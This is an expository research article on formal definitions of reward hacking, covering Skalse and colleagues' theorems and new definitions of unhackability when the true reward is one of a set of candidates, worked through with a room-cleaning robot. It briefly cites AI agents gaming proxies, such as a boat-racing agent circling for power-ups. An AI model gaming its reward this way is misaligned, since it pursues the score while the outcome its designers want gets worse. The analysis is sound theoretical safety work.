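# Reward hackability when the true reward is uncertain: unhackable against all, some or the average of the candidates

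## What makes a proxy reward hackable, and why is this so hard to avoid?

Some computer systems learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. Reward hacking happens when the score goes up while the outcome the designer cares about gets worse. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that builds such agents, the score is called a reward function. The true reward function expresses what the designer wants. The proxy reward is what training optimises instead, usually because nobody has managed to write the true reward down.

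Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that this standard is nearly impossible to meet, because over broad sets of possible behaviours a proxy passes only if it ranks every behaviour exactly as the true reward does. The only exception is the useless case of a reward that never varies. The theorem assumes one definite true reward. Often the designer can only name a set of candidates, and it is then unclear what "unhackable" should mean, though every answer builds on the case of a single true reward.

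### Policies, returns and visit counts

The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process. It consists of finite sets of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards.

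There is a second way to compute the return, and the whole theory rests on it. For each state and action, let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γ to the power t. These are the policy's visit counts. The return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. It works like a shopping bill, with visit counts as quantities and rewards as prices. A change of policy alters only the quantities, and for fixed prices the total is a linear function of them.

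Skalse and colleagues use a small environment in which the counts are easy to work out. An agent is in one of two places, X or Y, and chooses at each step where to be next. It starts in either place with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. Suppose its policy is always to go to X. If it starts at X, it stays there, which adds 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 to the count for staying at X. If it starts at Y, it moves to X on the first step and then stays, which adds 1 to the count for moving from Y to X and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 to the count for staying at X. Averaged over the two starts, the counts are 1.5 for staying at X and 0.5 for moving from Y to X. With a reward of 2 for that move and nothing for staying at X, the return is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

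Geometrically, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function is a direction. A policy's return under a reward function is how far its point lies along that direction.

### Reversals, and a robot that cleans three rooms

Take two reward functions with returns J₁ and J₂, and some set of policies. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable on that set if it contains policies π and π′ with

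J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of policies π and π′ is a reversal if moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The rewards are unhackable if the policy set contains no reversals. A tie is not a reversal, so an unhackable proxy may rise while the true reward stays the same.

Two kinds of unhackable pair are easy to find. Equivalent rewards order all policies in the set identically, so they never produce a reversal. A constant reward (the papers say "trivial") gives every policy in the set the same return, so it never produces one either, but a constant proxy gives training no basis for preferring one policy to another. The important question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

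The definition does not depend on how the optimiser searches. Any reversal counts, even one that training would never encounter, so an unhackable proxy would be safe under any search method. Skalse and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that reinforcement learning is poorly understood, often settles on suboptimal policies and sometimes jumps suddenly to new behaviour.

Their main example is a household robot that decides which of three rooms to clean: attic, bedroom and kitchen. It has eight deterministic policies, one for each set of rooms, and the return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. If the true values are [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy is [1, 1, 1], the proxy return is the number of rooms cleaned. This proxy is unhackable even though it values every room equally. A reversal would require a smaller set of rooms to be worth more than a larger one, but the best single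 room is worth 2 and the worst pair 2.5, and all three rooms are worth more than any pair.

If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the true values become [1, 1.5, 3]. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom has a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen alone has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 3. The proxy and true returns now rank these two options in opposite orders, so the same proxy is hackable. This happens once the kitchen's true value exceeds 2.5, the point where the two options have equal true returns.

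Leaving rooms out of the proxy altogether can also make it hackable. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1, 1], the proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable, but [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which reverses their true order.

Even with [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy succeeds only if the robot's policies are deterministic. Suppose the robot always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom half the time. Its expected proxy return is 1.5 and its expected true return is 1.75. If it cleans only the kitchen, the returns are 1 and 2. The first policy has the higher proxy return but the lower true return, which is a reversal.

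### Why almost every proxy fails

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this observation to policy sets that contain an open set, meaning that the set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all randomised policies is one example. On any such set, in any environment, two non-constant rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other must be equivalent.

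The proof first relates small changes in action probabilities to small changes in visit counts. A policy that gives every action some probability visits every state. Its visit counts then determine the policy, because the probability of action a in state s is the count F(s, a) divided by the sum of the counts for all actions in s. The map from policies to visit counts is therefore one-to-one on the open set. It is also continuous, and the spaces of policies and visit counts have the same dimension, the number of states times one less than the number of actions. By invariance of domain, a standard theorem of topology, the map sends an open set of policies to an open set of visit counts. Around some point, every small step in the space of visit counts therefore leads to the visit counts of an actual policy.

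Linearity does the rest. Let u₁ and u₂ be the directions, as vectors of length one, in which the proxy return and the true return grow fastest. Both exist because neither reward is constant. If they differ, take a small step along v = u₁ − u₂. The proxy return changes in proportion to u₁·v = 1 − u₁·u₂, which is positive. The true return changes in proportion to u₂·v = u₁·u₂ − 1, which is negative. The step is a reversal. (Skalse and colleagues argue through the surfaces on which each return is constant; the vector v is a shorter way to the same place.)

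An unhackable pair must therefore have u₁ = u₂. Two linear functions that grow fastest in the same direction differ only by a positive factor and an added constant, so J₂ = aJ₁ + b with a > 0, and the two rewards rank every policy in the set the same way. A designer who wants an unhackable proxy cannot simplify the true reward's ranking of policies, because if the two directions differ at all, some steps raise one return and lower the other.

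Equivalent rewards can have different formulas. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step shifts every policy's return by the same amount, which leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. The theorem constrains only this ordering.

If policies can have memory, there is an easier argument. Two non-constant unhackable rewards share a best policy and a worst one. The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start, then follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, so both returns rise linearly with λ. Any other policy matches one such mixture on the proxy and one on the true reward. If these are different mixtures, the one halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the pair would be hackable. The argument fails for memoryless policies because they can't remember the result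 of the coin toss. In a hallway, a memoryless blend of "always go left" and "always go right" picks a direction again at every step.

Theorem 1 still applies under two restrictions that Skalse and colleagues considered, both of which exclude policies that a competent learner would never produce. The first keeps only near-optimal policies, whose return is within some ε > 0 of the best. The second keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which in every state give one action a probability of at least δ, for some δ < 1. The theorem applies because both sets contain open sets. We can find one by starting from an optimal or deterministic policy and giving every other action a tiny probability. The return varies continuously with these probabilities, so further tiny changes in any direction stay within the tolerance.

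The environment with two places shows how little randomness is needed. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 3 for moving from X to Y, 2 for moving from Y to X, 1 for staying at Y and 0 for staying at X. Suppose the true reward is the same, except that moving from Y to X gives 1. Skalse and colleagues use this proxy, while the true reward and the comparison are added here as an illustration.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
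|---|---|---|
| Always go to X | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stay put | 1 | 1 |
| Always go to Y | 3 | 3 |
| Switch every step | 5 | 4 |

These four are all the deterministic policies, and there is no reversal among them. A reversal appears if we alter the policy of always going to X so that, when at X, the agent moves to Y one time in twenty. The altered policy has a proxy return of about 1.29 and a true return of about 0.76, while staying put has a return of 1 on both. The altered policy is therefore better than staying put under the proxy but worse under the true reward, even though both policies are at least 95% deterministic in every state.

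*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) has since given a more general proof. It studies agents that plan inside a learned model of their environment, and examines when that model ranks two policies in the opposite order to the real environment. The reward is fixed, but the transition probabilities differ between the model and the real environment. The same policy therefore has different visit counts in each, so the two returns are not linear functions of the same point, and the proof above does not apply.

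They work instead with the gradients of the two returns, the directions in which each return rises fastest as the action probabilities change. If the gradients at some policy are linearly independent, some direction raises one return and lowers the other, and a short step along it produces a reversal. If they point in exactly opposite directions, a short step along either gradient also produces a reversal. Most of the proof deals with the remaining case, in which the gradients point the same way everywhere. The policies that share a given value of the first return form a connected region. Moving within that region leaves the second return unchanged too, so the second return is an increasing function of the first and the orderings agree. Theorem 1 follows as a special case. The proof still uses visit counts, but the conclusion no longer depends on both returns being linear in the same counts.

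### Finite policy sets, and a correction

The robot example had an unhackable proxy because its set of eight policies was finite. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this: on a finite policy set, every reward R has another reward that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither constant nor equivalent to R. They find one by gradually changing R into −R along a path that avoids constant rewards. By the end of the path, every strict ranking of policies has reversed. Each ranking must pass through a tie before it reverses, so the reward at the first such tie treats two policies as equal that R ranked differently, but has not yet reversed any of R's rankings.

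The theorem as first published required only two policies with different visit counts. Bhamidipaty and colleagues showed that this condition is too weak. With exactly two policies, a second reward can only rank them the same way, rank them the opposite way, or tie them, which makes it equivalent, hackable or constant. The same happens whenever all the visit counts lie on a single line, because one number then determines how a reward ranks every pair of policies, and a reward that ties two different points on the line ties them all. The error in the original proof is in a count of dimensions. When the visit counts lie on a line, the constant rewards form a hyperplane that separates R from −R, so every path between the two has to cross it.

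The corrected theorem adds the condition that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the change minor, which seems fair. Three policies whose visit counts form a triangle are enough to meet the condition, and the cleaning robot and the table above both meet it easily.

Theorem 2 offers a designer only a modest guarantee, however. Some unhackable partner exists, but it may differ from the true reward only in one extra tie. The guarantee also holds only while the agent keeps to the finite list of policies, and learning algorithms commonly explore by randomising, which can take the agent off that list. Nobody has fully worked out which infinite sets without an open subset also allow such a partner. One that does consists of a policy A and all mixtures of two worse policies, B and C. A proxy that ties B with C and ranks A above both is unhackable on this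 set. Other infinite sets without an open subset allow no such partner.

### How much the definition proves

Later papers have kept the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as canonical and "particularly strict", and proves its unhackability result for a set of just two policies, the optimal one for the repaired proxy and a reference policy. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the definition to language models, treating the model's distribution over responses as the policy and the average reward over prompts and sampled responses as the return.

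Skalse and colleagues say that the definition is "arguably too strict". Their main complaint is that it treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically, so behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return counts against a proxy as heavily as the reverse. For example, if an agent trained to wash dishes solved climate change instead, it would score poorly on the dish-washing reward and very well on the designer's real values. That possibility is enough for a reversal, even though the agent is very unlikely to learn such behaviour. They argue that simple behaviours of this sort still matter, because they could appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy, and the true reward could then fall as optimisation continues. They suggest ignoring small reversals or weighting pairs of policies by how likely they are to arise in training.

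They also warn that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy produced reward hacking in five of nine settings. In the cleaning robot example, the proxy [1, 1, 1] is hackable against [1, 1.5, 3], yet a robot that fully maximises it cleans all three rooms, which is also the best possible outcome under the true values. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful.

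These objections limit what one can infer from Theorem 1. The theorem rules out a guarantee that improving the proxy will never lower the true reward, but it does not estimate how often the true reward will fall, or by how much.

### Why the true reward is often only a set

All of this assumes that a designer can write down the true reward and compare the proxy with it, but a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. In practice, people infer the reward from evidence, such as demonstrations of good behaviour or choices between two courses of action, and the evidence usually fits many rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that this ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data.

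Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards consistent with the feedback the "feasible set". An optimal demonstration is consistent with every reward under which the demonstrated policy has the highest attainable return. A statement that one course of events is at least as good as another is consistent with every reward that gives the first at least as high a return as the second. Several pieces of feedback leave only the rewards consistent with all of them, and that set may still be large.

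Some work also assigns probabilities to the candidates. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward that the designer wrote as evidence about the one that the designer meant. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind, and from this it infers a probability distribution over true rewards. If the designer had in mind a home without a kitchen, the written reward gives no information about the value of a clean kitchen. Marklund and colleagues see uncertainty even when no data is missing, because people who could in principle spell out their preferences, given enough time, are still unsure beforehand which formula would capture them.

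The owner of the cleaning robot may be in this position. Suppose she values the attic at 1 and the bedroom at 1.5, and knows only that the kitchen matters at least as much as the bedroom, so every kitchen value of 1.5 or more is a candidate. The proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable on the eight deterministic policies against candidates with a kitchen value of up to 2.5, and hackable against those with a higher one.

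## What definitions are possible when the true reward is one of a set?

Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot narrows the kitchen's value down to two possibilities. With probability 0.75 the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], and with probability 0.25 they are [1, 1.5, 3]. As before, the robot's policies are deterministic and its proxy is [1, 1, 1], which is unhackable against the first candidate and hackable against the second.

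A definition for a set of true rewards must specify how to combine the verdicts for the individual candidates. There are several ways to do this, and no published paper appears to compare them for hackability. The definitions below extend the idea of a reversal to a set, using existing rules from decision theory and reward learning. The implications between them are short deductions, not published theorems.

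### Five definitions

Fix an environment, a policy set, a proxy P and an admissible set T, which contains the reward functions that might be the true reward given what the designer knows. Assume that T has at least one member. Call a pair of policies (π, π′) a step up if moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return, and let U be the set of all steps up. The gain of a step under an admissible reward R is the change in the true return if R is the true reward:

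G_R(π, π′) = J_R(π′) − J_R(π).

A reversal is then a step up with a negative gain. In the formulas, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

The universal definition requires the proxy to be unhackable against every admissible reward. No step up may have a negative gain, whichever member of T is the true reward:

∀R ∈ T ∀u ∈ U: G_R(u) ≥ 0.

The existential definition requires the proxy to be unhackable against at least one admissible reward. Some single member of T must give every step up a gain of zero or more:

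∃R ∈ T ∀u ∈ U: G_R(u) ≥ 0.

A weaker requirement is the absence of a unanimous reversal, meaning a step up that lowers the return under every admissible reward. To rule these out, each step up needs some member of T under which its gain is not negative:

∀u ∈ U ∃R ∈ T: G_R(u) ≥ 0.

Two more definitions need a prior, which assigns probabilities to the members of T. One tests the proxy against the mean reward, the average of the admissible rewards weighted by their probabilities. Returns are linear in the reward, so the gain of a step under the mean reward is the average of its gains, and the condition is

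∀u ∈ U: E[G_R(u)] ≥ 0.

The other expected definition draws a reward from the prior and asks how likely it is that the proxy is hackable against it. The designer chooses a tolerance δ, and the proxy passes if

Pr(∃u ∈ U: G_R(u) < 0) ≤ δ.

Skalse and colleagues use the phrase "probabilistic unhackability" for a different idea. They suggest counting the policies that the proxy puts in the wrong order, which would require assumptions about the policies that training is likely to encounter. Their proposal has a fixed true reward and a probability distribution over policies, whereas the definition above has a distribution over true rewards.

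A constant proxy has no steps up, so it passes all five tests.

### The verdicts for the cleaning robot

With two candidate rewards and eight policies, every verdict on hackability depends on the same step up, from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and the bedroom. This step gains 0.5 if the kitchen is worth 2 and loses 0.5 if it is worth 3. Every other step up increases the reward under both candidates.

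| Definition | Evidence | Verdict on [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | [1, 1.5, 3] has a reversal | Fails |
| Existential | [1, 1.5, 2] has no reversal | Passes |
| No unanimous reversal | The only step that loses under [1, 1.5, 3] gains under [1, 1.5, 2] | Passes |
| Mean reward | The mean is [1, 1.5, 2.25], and the step gains 0.25 | Passes |
| Probability of hackability | Only [1, 1.5, 3] has a reversal | Probability 0.25, so it passes if δ is at least 0.25 |

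These verdicts are for the deterministic robot. If the robot can randomise, Theorem 1 makes the same proxy hackable against both candidates.

### Why the order of the quantifiers matters

The existential definition and the absence of a unanimous reversal differ only in the order of "there is a reward" and "for every step up". In the existential definition, "there is a reward" comes first, so the same reward must work for every step, whereas the absence of a unanimous reversal allows a different reward for each step.

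A second owner knows that one room matters far more to her household than the others, but cannot remember whether it is the kitchen or the attic. The candidates are [1, 1.5, 3] and [3, 1.5, 1], and the proxy is still [1, 1, 1]. Under [1, 1.5, 3], the only reversal is the step from the kitchen alone to the attic and bedroom. Under [3, 1.5, 1], the only reversal is the step from the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen. The proxy is hackable against both candidates, so it fails the existential test. But the two reversals are different steps, so there is no unanimous reversal.

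Economists have studied the same two rules for people who cannot settle on one probability distribution over future events. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, describe two well-known models. In Bewley's, a person ranks one option at least as high as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution they have in mind. This rule is transitive but leaves some pairs of options unranked. In Lehrer and Teper's, the expected utility only has to be at least as high under one of the distributions. This rule ranks every pair but is not transitive.

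Transitivity fails in the second owner's house. Under one of her candidates, [3, 1.5, 1], cleaning the attic alone is at least as good as cleaning the kitchen alone. Under the other, [1, 1.5, 3], cleaning the kitchen alone is at least as good as cleaning the attic and bedroom. Yet cleaning the attic alone is worse than cleaning the attic and bedroom under both. The first two comparisons cannot be combined because they rely on different candidates. The existential definition avoids this problem because a single reward orders all the policies consistently.

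A related vocabulary comes from methods for choosing among options with several criteria, which keep all the value functions that fit a person's stated judgements. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) calls option a "necessarily preferred" to b if a is at least as good under all of these functions, and "possibly preferred" if it is at least as good under at least one. In these terms, the universal definition says that the higher end of every step up is necessarily preferred to the lower end. "Possibly preferred" matches the absence of a unanimous reversal rather than the existential definition, because the function that satisfies it can differ from one pair of options to the next.

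The order of operations also matters for cautious planning. The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* considers a robot that has several candidate rewards and plans for the worst of them. The robot can pick the worst candidate once for a whole trajectory or separately at each time step. Picking separately is more conservative, since different candidates can then count against different parts of the same trajectory. It was also substantially more robust in preliminary tests. The appendix suggests that this may be because the robot had only a sample of candidates, and with separate picks a sampled reward had to be pessimistic about only one type of terrain, not every type at once. For hackability, the freedom to switch candidates instead makes the test more lenient, because the switching favours the proxy.

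### Which definitions imply which

If a proxy passes the universal test, it also passes the existential one. T has at least one member, and the proxy is unhackable against that member. (If T were empty, the universal condition would hold for lack of anything to check, while the existential condition would fail.)

A proxy that passes the existential test has no unanimous reversal. Let R* be an admissible reward against which the proxy is unhackable. No step up lowers the return under R*, so no step up lowers the return under every admissible reward.

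Neither implication holds in reverse. The first owner's proxy passes the existential test but fails the universal one, and the second owner's proxy has no unanimous reversal but fails the existential test.

The mean-reward definition is also weaker than the universal definition and stronger than one that rules out only unanimous reversals. If a step's gain is at least zero under every admissible reward, its average gain is at least zero too. If its gain is negative under every admissible reward, the average is also negative, so the mean-reward test detects the reversal.

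Neither the mean-reward definition nor the existential definition implies the other. If the second owner considers her two candidates equally likely, the mean reward is [2, 1.5, 2]. The proxy is unhackable against this mean, because the worst pair of rooms, at 3.5, is worth more than the best single room, at 2. The proxy therefore passes the mean-reward test, but it fails the existential test because it is hackable against the true reward with probability 1. The opposite happens if the first owner's probabilities are swapped, so that the kitchen is worth 3 with probability 0.75. The mean reward becomes [1, 1.5, 2.75], and the proxy is hackable against it, but the proxy still passes the existential test because it is unhackable against the candidate [1, 1.5, 2].

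A proxy that passes the universal test has probability 0 of being hackable. If the probability is below 1, some admissible reward has no reversals with the proxy, so the proxy passes the existential test. The converses of both statements also hold when T is finite and every reward in it has positive probability. They may fail when T is infinite, because a single reward can then have probability zero.

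If T contains only one reward, all five definitions reduce to the original. "Every member" and "at least one member" then refer to the same reward, a unanimous reversal is an ordinary reversal, and the mean reward is that reward. The probability of hackability is either 0 or 1, so any tolerance below 1 gives the original test.

The definitions can also agree on a larger set. Skalse and colleagues, in their work on what data can reveal about a reward, point out that ambiguity is harmless if all the compatible rewards lead to the same result in the intended use, which here is finding reversals. If all the admissible rewards are equivalent, they have the same reversals with the proxy, and so does the mean reward, so the definitions agree. They can still disagree when the proxy is hackable against every candidate. The second owner's proxy is hackable against both of hers, but because of different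 steps, so it has no unanimous reversal.

### What each definition tells a designer

The universal definition is the one to use for a safety guarantee. If a proxy satisfies it, raising the proxy's return does not lower the true return. This holds only if the designer has included the true reward in T.

Checking a proxy against one typical candidate does not show that it is unhackable against the others, because unhackability is not transitive. Skalse and colleagues note this for constant rewards, but it also happens with rewards that vary. On the robot's eight policies, [1, 1, 1] is unhackable with respect to [1, 1.5, 2.5], which is unhackable with respect to [1, 1.5, 3], but [1, 1, 1] is hackable with respect to [1, 1.5, 3]. Under [1, 1.5, 2.5], the kitchen alone is worth as much as the attic and bedroom together. It is worth less than them under [1, 1, 1] and more under [1, 1.5, 3].

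Some training methods already protect against every member of a set, though they compare fewer policies. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) define the set as every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, measured over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward in this set. The correlation doesn't limit the reward for actions that the reference policy never takes, so the worst reward for those actions can be arbitrarily low. A designer who defines T this way gets protection only for behaviour that the reference policy covers.

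Such caution can mean giving up true return. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a method that treats every reward within a certain angle of the proxy as a candidate and stops training before any of them falls. Further training would almost surely lower one candidate but raise most of the others. Stopping therefore loses true return if the true reward is among those that would have risen.

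Under the existential definition, a proxy passes if it is unhackable against at least one reward the designer might want. A pass is weak evidence of safety, because that reward may not be the true one. A failure is much more informative, since it means the proxy is hackable against every reward in T, and therefore against the true one if T contains it. A unanimous reversal is more informative still, because it identifies a particular change of policy that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, whichever candidate that is.

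The expected definitions allow some risk of loss. The mean-reward test checks only whether each increase in the proxy reward raises the true reward on average across the candidates. For the first owner's robot, moving from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom has an average gain of 0.25, which is compatible with a one-in-four chance of losing 0.5. *Inverse Reward Design* objects to planning with an average because doing so discards the uncertainty that the inference was meant to capture.

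The probability of hackability reflects the uncertainty but not the size of the losses. If the first owner's less likely value for the kitchen were 10 instead of 3, the probability would still be 0.25, but the loss from the bad step would rise from 0.5 to 7.5. The proxy would then fail the mean-reward test, because the kitchen's mean value would rise to 4. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) similarly criticize a percentile criterion for choosing policies as neither fully Bayesian nor a bound on performance.

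Researchers who choose policies under an uncertain reward have much the same options. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into best-case, worst-case and on-average groups. Best-case methods pick any reward that fits the demonstrations and optimise it, which the paper calls "overly optimistic". Worst-case methods can be too conservative, and Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging as a compromise. But they judge a policy by how far it falls short of the best available one, so their preference does not carry over directly to a test based on reversals.

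A designer can also try to shrink T. Regan and Boutilier do this by asking the user yes-or-no questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", and each answer removes part of the set. Removing candidates can turn a failure into a pass under the universal definition, but never the reverse. Under the existential definition, or when the test is the absence of a unanimous reversal, it can only turn a pass into a failure. The first owner needs to answer only one question, whether a clean kitchen is worth at least 2.5. If she says no, only [1, 1.5, 2] remains and the proxy passes every test. If she says yes, only [1, 1.5, 3] remains and the proxy fails every test for any tolerance below 1.

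## Can a proxy be unhackable against every admissible reward?

On a broad policy set, a useful proxy can almost never be unhackable against every admissible reward. By Theorem 1, a non-constant proxy that is unhackable against a non-constant true reward must be equivalent to it. Suppose the admissible set T contains two non-constant rewards, R₁ and R₂, that are not equivalent. A non-constant proxy that was unhackable against both would have to rank all policies as R₁ does and also as R₂ does, which is impossible, so only constant proxies are unhackable against every reward in T. No published theorem appears to state this consequence of Theorem 1.

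With a single true reward, the designer could pass the test by using that reward as the proxy. This no longer works with R₁ and R₂ as candidates, because each is hackable against the other. Skalse and colleagues concluded from Theorem 1 that a reward function must encode broad human values or risk being hacked. Under the universal definition, even a reward that encodes the right values perfectly fails, unless the evidence excludes every non-constant reward that ranks policies differently. If R₁ happens to be the true reward, training on it is safe from hacking, but R₁ still fails the test because the designer cannot know that it is the true reward.

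Constant members of T make no difference, since no change of policy lowers their return. For a broad policy set, the answer therefore depends only on the non-constant members. If there are none, every proxy is unhackable against every member of T. If there are some and they are all equivalent to each other, the only unhackable proxies are constant or equivalent to them. Otherwise, only constant proxies are unhackable.

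This restriction comes from the linearity of returns, not from the demand to agree with several functions at once. Skalse points out in a later summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, that functions of a single number can be unhackable without being equivalent. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises everywhere, and ReLU is 0 for negative x and x otherwise. Neither ReLU nor its mirror image, which is x for negative x and 0 otherwise, ever falls when tanh rises. Tanh is thus unhackable against two functions that are not equivalent. Linear functions cannot do this, because they cannot be flat in one region and rise in another.

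According to the same summary, Theorem 1 also covers the set of policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. Keeping the agent near a trusted policy therefore does not avoid the problem with the universal definition, as long as the definition compares every pair of policies in that neighbourhood.

### How little uncertainty it takes

Suppose a designer knows that the true reward differs from a non-constant proxy P by at most a small ε in any state and action. The admissible set is then a ball around P, which includes rewards that point in a slightly different direction. By the proof of Theorem 1, these rewards are not equivalent to P, so P is hackable against some admissible reward however small ε is.

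The exception is an environment in which visit counts vary along only one dimension. For a broad policy set, this means a single state with two actions. A reward can then only rank one action higher, rank the other higher, or tie them. Suppose the proxy gives the actions rewards of 3 and 1. If each number is accurate to within 1, every candidate rewards the first action at least as much as the second, so the proxy is unhackable against all of them. If each number could be off by 1.5, the true rewards might be 1.5 and 2.5, and only constant proxies are unhackable against every candidate.

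More evidence helps on a broad policy set only if it eventually leaves nothing but equivalent candidates (and perhaps constant ones). *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates the exact condition for equivalence. Two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by three kinds of change:

- multiplying the reward by a positive number;
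- potential shaping, the adjustment by a function Φ of the state described earlier;
- redistributing reward among the possible next states, while keeping the expected reward of each action the same.

Some demonstrations can in principle narrow the candidates this far. If a demonstrator takes better actions more often than worse ones, according to a formula the designer knows, the designer can infer from the frequencies how much better each action is. The paper concludes that a learning method based on the right formula recovers a reward with the true ordering of policies. That reward would pass the universal test. But the result assumes that the formula is correct and that the demonstrator's exact action probabilities are known. A finite number of demonstrations gives only estimates of these probabilities, so a small region of candidates remains.

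Whether two rewards are equivalent also depends on the environment. Suppose a robot carrying a vase delivers it intact nine times in ten. A reward of 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one then has the same expected value as a reward of 0.9 in either case. If leaving the vase in place is worth 0.7, carrying it is better under both rewards. On a slippery floor where half the vases break, carrying is worth 0.5 under the first reward and still 0.9 under the second, so it is better only under the second. A proxy that is unhackable in the home where the owner gave the demonstrations can therefore be hackable in another home.

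### Finite policy sets and contested comparisons

On a finite policy set, a useful proxy sometimes passes. Call a comparison between two policies contested if one admissible reward ranks the first policy strictly higher and another ranks the second strictly higher. A proxy passes the universal test if and only if it meets two conditions:

- it gives the two policies in every contested comparison the same return;
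- it does not reverse any other comparison that an admissible reward ranks strictly.

Both conditions are necessary. If a proxy strictly ranks a contested comparison, some admissible reward ranks it the opposite way, which is a reversal. Breaking the second condition is a reversal by definition. To see that the conditions are also sufficient, suppose a proxy meets both, but some change that raises its return lowers the return under an admissible reward. The proxy ties every contested comparison, so this one must be uncontested, and the second condition forbids reversing it.

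Let d be the difference between the visit counts of two policies in a contested comparison. To tie them, the proxy must satisfy Σ P(s, a) × d(s, a) = 0, which is one linear equation in the proxy's values. Each contested comparison whose d is not a linear combination of earlier ones removes one dimension from the set of possible proxies. If these differences span the whole space of differences between policies, the proxy must tie every pair of policies, so only constant proxies remain.

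This argument also gives a second proof for broad policy sets. If R₁ and R₂ grow fastest in different directions, an open set of directions raises one and lowers the other. From a suitable policy, every small step in one of these directions gives a contested comparison. These directions span the whole space, so only constant proxies can be unhackable against both rewards.

Skalse and colleagues use similar equations to determine when a single true reward has a simplification, meaning a proxy that turns some of its strict preferences into ties and keeps all of its existing ties. They call the set of solutions the "equality-preserving space". The true reward is always a solution in their problem because the required ties are its own. With several candidates, the required ties come from disagreements between them, so a candidate that has a strict preference in a contested comparison is not a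 solution. Theorem 2 guarantees that, under mild conditions, each candidate has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to it, but different candidates may need different proxies.

### A proxy that passes for the cleaning robot

The first owner's candidate rewards, [1, 1.5, 2] and [1, 1.5, 3], rank all but one of the 28 pairs of deterministic policies the same way. The exception is the attic and bedroom versus the kitchen alone.

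| Rooms cleaned | [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1.5, 3] | Proxy [1, 1, 2] | Proxy [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Attic and kitchen | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| All three | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 3 |

The proxy [1, 1, 2] passes. Its returns never decrease from one row to the next, and neither do those under [1, 1.5, 2]. The returns under [1, 1.5, 3] decrease only from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom, where the proxy's returns are tied. The proxy [1, 1, 1] fails because its return increases at that step, while the return under [1, 1.5, 3] decreases.

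Neither candidate passes as a proxy, even though either may be exactly right, because each ranks the contested pair strictly. The proxies that pass are cruder rewards that tie this pair, and they are those of the form [a, b, a + b] with 0 ≤ a ≤ b. For example, [1, 1.5, 2.5] ties only the contested pair, whereas [1, 1, 2] also ties the attic with the bedroom.

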